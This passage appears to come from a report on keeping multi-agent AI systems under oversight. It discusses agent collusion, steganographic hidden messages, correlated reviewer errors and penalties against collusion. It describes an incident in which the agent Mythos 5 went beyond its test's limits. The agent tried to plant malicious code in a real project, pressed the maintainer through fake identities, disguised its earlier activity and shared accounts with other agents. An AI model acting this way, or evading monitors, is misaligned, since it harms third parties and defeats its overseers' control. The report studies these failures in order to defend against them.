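The count of 11 models is weak support for Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that most models tend to collude unprompted. If the channel had no effect and each model's result were a coin toss, 11 or more of the 19 would show a gain about 32 percent of the time. Fifteen or more would show one only about 1 percent of the time, so the instruction clearly mattered. A second channel also helps two agents coordinate for innocent reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. In a message they print as an example of the unprompted case, one agent tells another which job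 it is taking so that they don't both do it.

Agents instructed to collude did not always succeed. Some planned collusion in their messages but then made ordinary choices, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A company that reads only its agents' messages may therefore raise false alarms, and it may also miss collusion that shows only in the agents' actions.

Agents without a private channel might create one by hiding messages in ordinary text, a technique called steganography. Motwani and colleagues studied this among language-model agents in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), and research of this kind suggests that simple monitors can miss such messages. Mathew and colleagues (2025) trained a sender and a receiver to communicate this way. Experiments that train or instruct models to hide messages show what models can learn to do, but not how often they would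 do it unasked.

### The same mistake without any contact

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of harmful purchases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same purchase 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. If they miss exactly the same purchases, the joint rate is 10 percent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, for two reviewers who each miss a share m,

joint miss rate = m² + ρ·m(1 − m),

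where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5 percent, which is much closer to having one reviewer than to having two independent ones.

Adding reviewers may not help if they make the same mistakes. Suppose every model misses the same 5 percent of harmful purchases, and the reviewers' other mistakes are independent. Two reviewers that each miss 10 percent overall will then both miss about 5.3 percent, and ten such reviewers will still all miss about 5 percent.

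Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard, they compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Goel and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Kim and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

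The 60 percent figure can't go into the formula above because it is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not the chance that both are wrong. If reviewers can only accept or refuse a payment, there is only one wrong answer, so two reviewers who are both wrong always agree.

A hiring simulation in the same paper comes closer to measuring joint decisions. Each of 20 firms interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰ = 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because some applicants suit the job better. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't assume that the other 19 firms will judge independently.

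Shared mistakes also distort reviews of one model by another. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, using each judge's own answers as the key. Judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and too little to more accurate ones. Suppose a worker model gets some questions wrong, and the reviewer is also wrong on 40 percent of these. If the reviewer picks among three wrong answers at random, it endorses 13 percent of the worker's mistakes. If it picks the same wrong answer as the worker 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, it endorses 24 percent. This looks like favouritism, although the reviewer may not know whose work it is marking. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models similar to themselves.

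### One agent behind several accounts

A rule that requires three principals for a payment usually checks for three accounts. An agent that can open accounts can satisfy such a rule alone, or use the extra accounts to pressure whoever has to approve.

In July 2026 an agent tried the second of these on a real person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an unrelated public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code as a proposed change, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The news site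 The Record reports that the fake accounts posted endorsements of the agent's own actions. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

The maintainer refused the code. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. The fake accounts could only make one agent's request look like the opinion of several people. They could not accept the change, so the agent still needed the maintainer to do it.

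AI agents can also be swayed by how many others appear to support a claim. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, several agents had instructions to repeat a false claim about a colleague, for example that it was away all week. The other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. These were separate agents, but one agent with several accounts could exploit the same tendency if its listeners judged a claim by the number of names behind it. The false belief disrupted the group's schedule less than its spread might suggest.

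In AISI's test, agents that were supposed to work separately also cooperated. One left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. This was not collusion as defined here, because none of these agents had the job of checking another. But sharing accounts would defeat dynamic separation of duty, because nobody could tell from the record which agent had acted.

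AISI found actions outside the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The rate is not a guide to ordinary use, because the filters were missing and a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The agents had no instructions for or against deceiving anyone. AISI found similar behaviour even in some runs where the agent had the information it needed to solve the challenge properly.

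### Bans and penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated their market experiment with a ban on collusion in the agents' prompts, and again with enforced penalties. In the penalty version, a program checked for signs of a divided market, such as one firm dominating a good. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could return to good standing by competing again. The program didn't directly change the agents' decisions.

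| Rules | Average score (0 to 4) | Strong or severe (% of runs) | Severe (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 71.1 | 50.0 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9 | 44.4 |
| Enforced penalties | 1.82 | 24.4 | 5.6 |

The ban made little difference overall, and the average score of one model, GPT-5 Mini, rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under it. Penalties lowered the score for every pairing of models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain this with a simple condition. If p is the chance of punishment, S its cost and Δπ the extra profit from collusion, penalties deter a profit-seeking firm when

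pS ≥ Δπ.

In the example above, dividing the market well brings each firm an extra 356 a round. A fine of 35 percent of 1,800 is 630, so it deters only if the chance of punishment is at least 56 percent. A fine of the full 1,800 deters if the chance is at least about 20 percent.

The reduction is large, but the program punished the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion. An agent could have learned to avoid those patterns while finding another way to limit competition, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such gaming as a limitation. The threat of penalties was not enough on its own, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. Agents under penalties also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

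The result also depends on the agents pursuing profit, which a fine reduces. A purchasing agent told only to get the office's printers delivered has no such reason to avoid a fine. A company would have to make the penalty affect the agent's task, for instance by suspending its permission to place orders.

### Different models

Buying the second agent from another developer as a precaution didn't prevent collusion in the market experiment. Without rules, pairs of the same model averaged a score of 3.0, and mixed pairs averaged 3.2. The experiment included only three mixed pairs, with 15 runs each, but the results give no sign that agents need a common developer to settle into dividing the market.

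Using models from different developers somewhat reduces shared mistakes. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and models with the same underlying architecture did so 7.6 points more often. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. All these models are now old, but if the pattern still holds, today's best models may share even more of their mistakes, even when different companies make them.

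A more accurate reviewer can still be the better choice, but its accuracy has to make up for the errors it shares with the other reviewer. Two independent reviewers that each miss 10 percent of cases will both miss 1 percent. If the misses of a more accurate pair have a correlation of 0.5, each reviewer must miss only about 2 percent to match that rate. A company can compare pairs by giving them the same known cases of fraud and counting how many both reviewers in each pair miss. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend checking each combination of judge and model against correct answers.

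### Different information

Reviewers can also fail together because they see the same incomplete evidence, as the guard models did when they read DecompBench's steps one at a time.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up to the July incident, shows how far added information can change a model's judgement. The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the model would have had just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

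When asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds once the prompt had about four additions. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often carried out attacks that they called harmful when asked.

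A second copy of Mythos 5 with only the original summary would probably have approved the attack, but a copy with better information would probably have objected. A separate reviewer may therefore help even when it is the same model as the worker, provided that it has evidence the worker lacks or ignores. This is an inference from the results of Järviniemi and colleagues, who asked questions and did not test a reviewer that could stop the agent.

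They also found that using a different model would not have fully solved the problem. When they asked the models whether the maintainer was real, all of them sometimes gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was part of the simulation. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have that file too. Mythos 5 gave bad reasons most often, but every model's clearly invalid reasons supported the same wrong conclusion.

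### Limits on channels between agents

Nakamura and colleagues tested two ways to hinder agents that had instructions to collude or mislead. They audited the private channel, and they had agents verify claims instead of believing each other's messages. Both methods significantly reduced the collusion or the spread of false claims. Verification makes sense because the colluders' most reliable tactic was to present a bad choice as helpful advice. Claiming authority or trading favours sometimes backfired, because both colluders then went for the same task and got in each other's way.

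Closing channels can't stop every form of cooperation. The firms in the market experiment had no channel and responded only to each other's sales. AISI's agents used a public website that their operators had not thought of as a channel between agents. In a purchasing system, agents could signal to each other through orders and payments, which they need to see to do their work.

Limits matter most for agents that control something the others need. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to lower the group's results, even if their own results suffered. Groups without saboteurs had a shortfall of 0.04 to 0.09, where 0 is the best possible result. The shortfall rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 when the saboteurs included the agent that distributed supplies. When that agent was not a saboteur, the shortfall was 0.13 to 0.20 with GPT models and only 0.07 with Kimi-K2-Instruct.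 A company with limited time for audits should start with agents that control money or supplies. Adding copies of such an agent increases the risk, since each copy can do the same damage alone.

### Human approval for selected steps

A human reviewer may notice things that every model misses, and can't be a copy of the agent under review. Some products already require both a human and a model to review certain actions, as *AuthorityLens* found in Gemini CLI.

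The maintainer who refused the malicious code is one encouraging case, but it was not a test of human approval. AISI warns that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. It also describes a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. Both people judged the code itself rather than relying on what other accounts said about it.

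A company can make this easier by asking for approval only at steps that are hard to undo, such as a payment to a new supplier, and by giving the approver evidence from a source other than the agent. For the false printer order, that could be a delivery record from the carrier or confirmation by phone from the warehouse.
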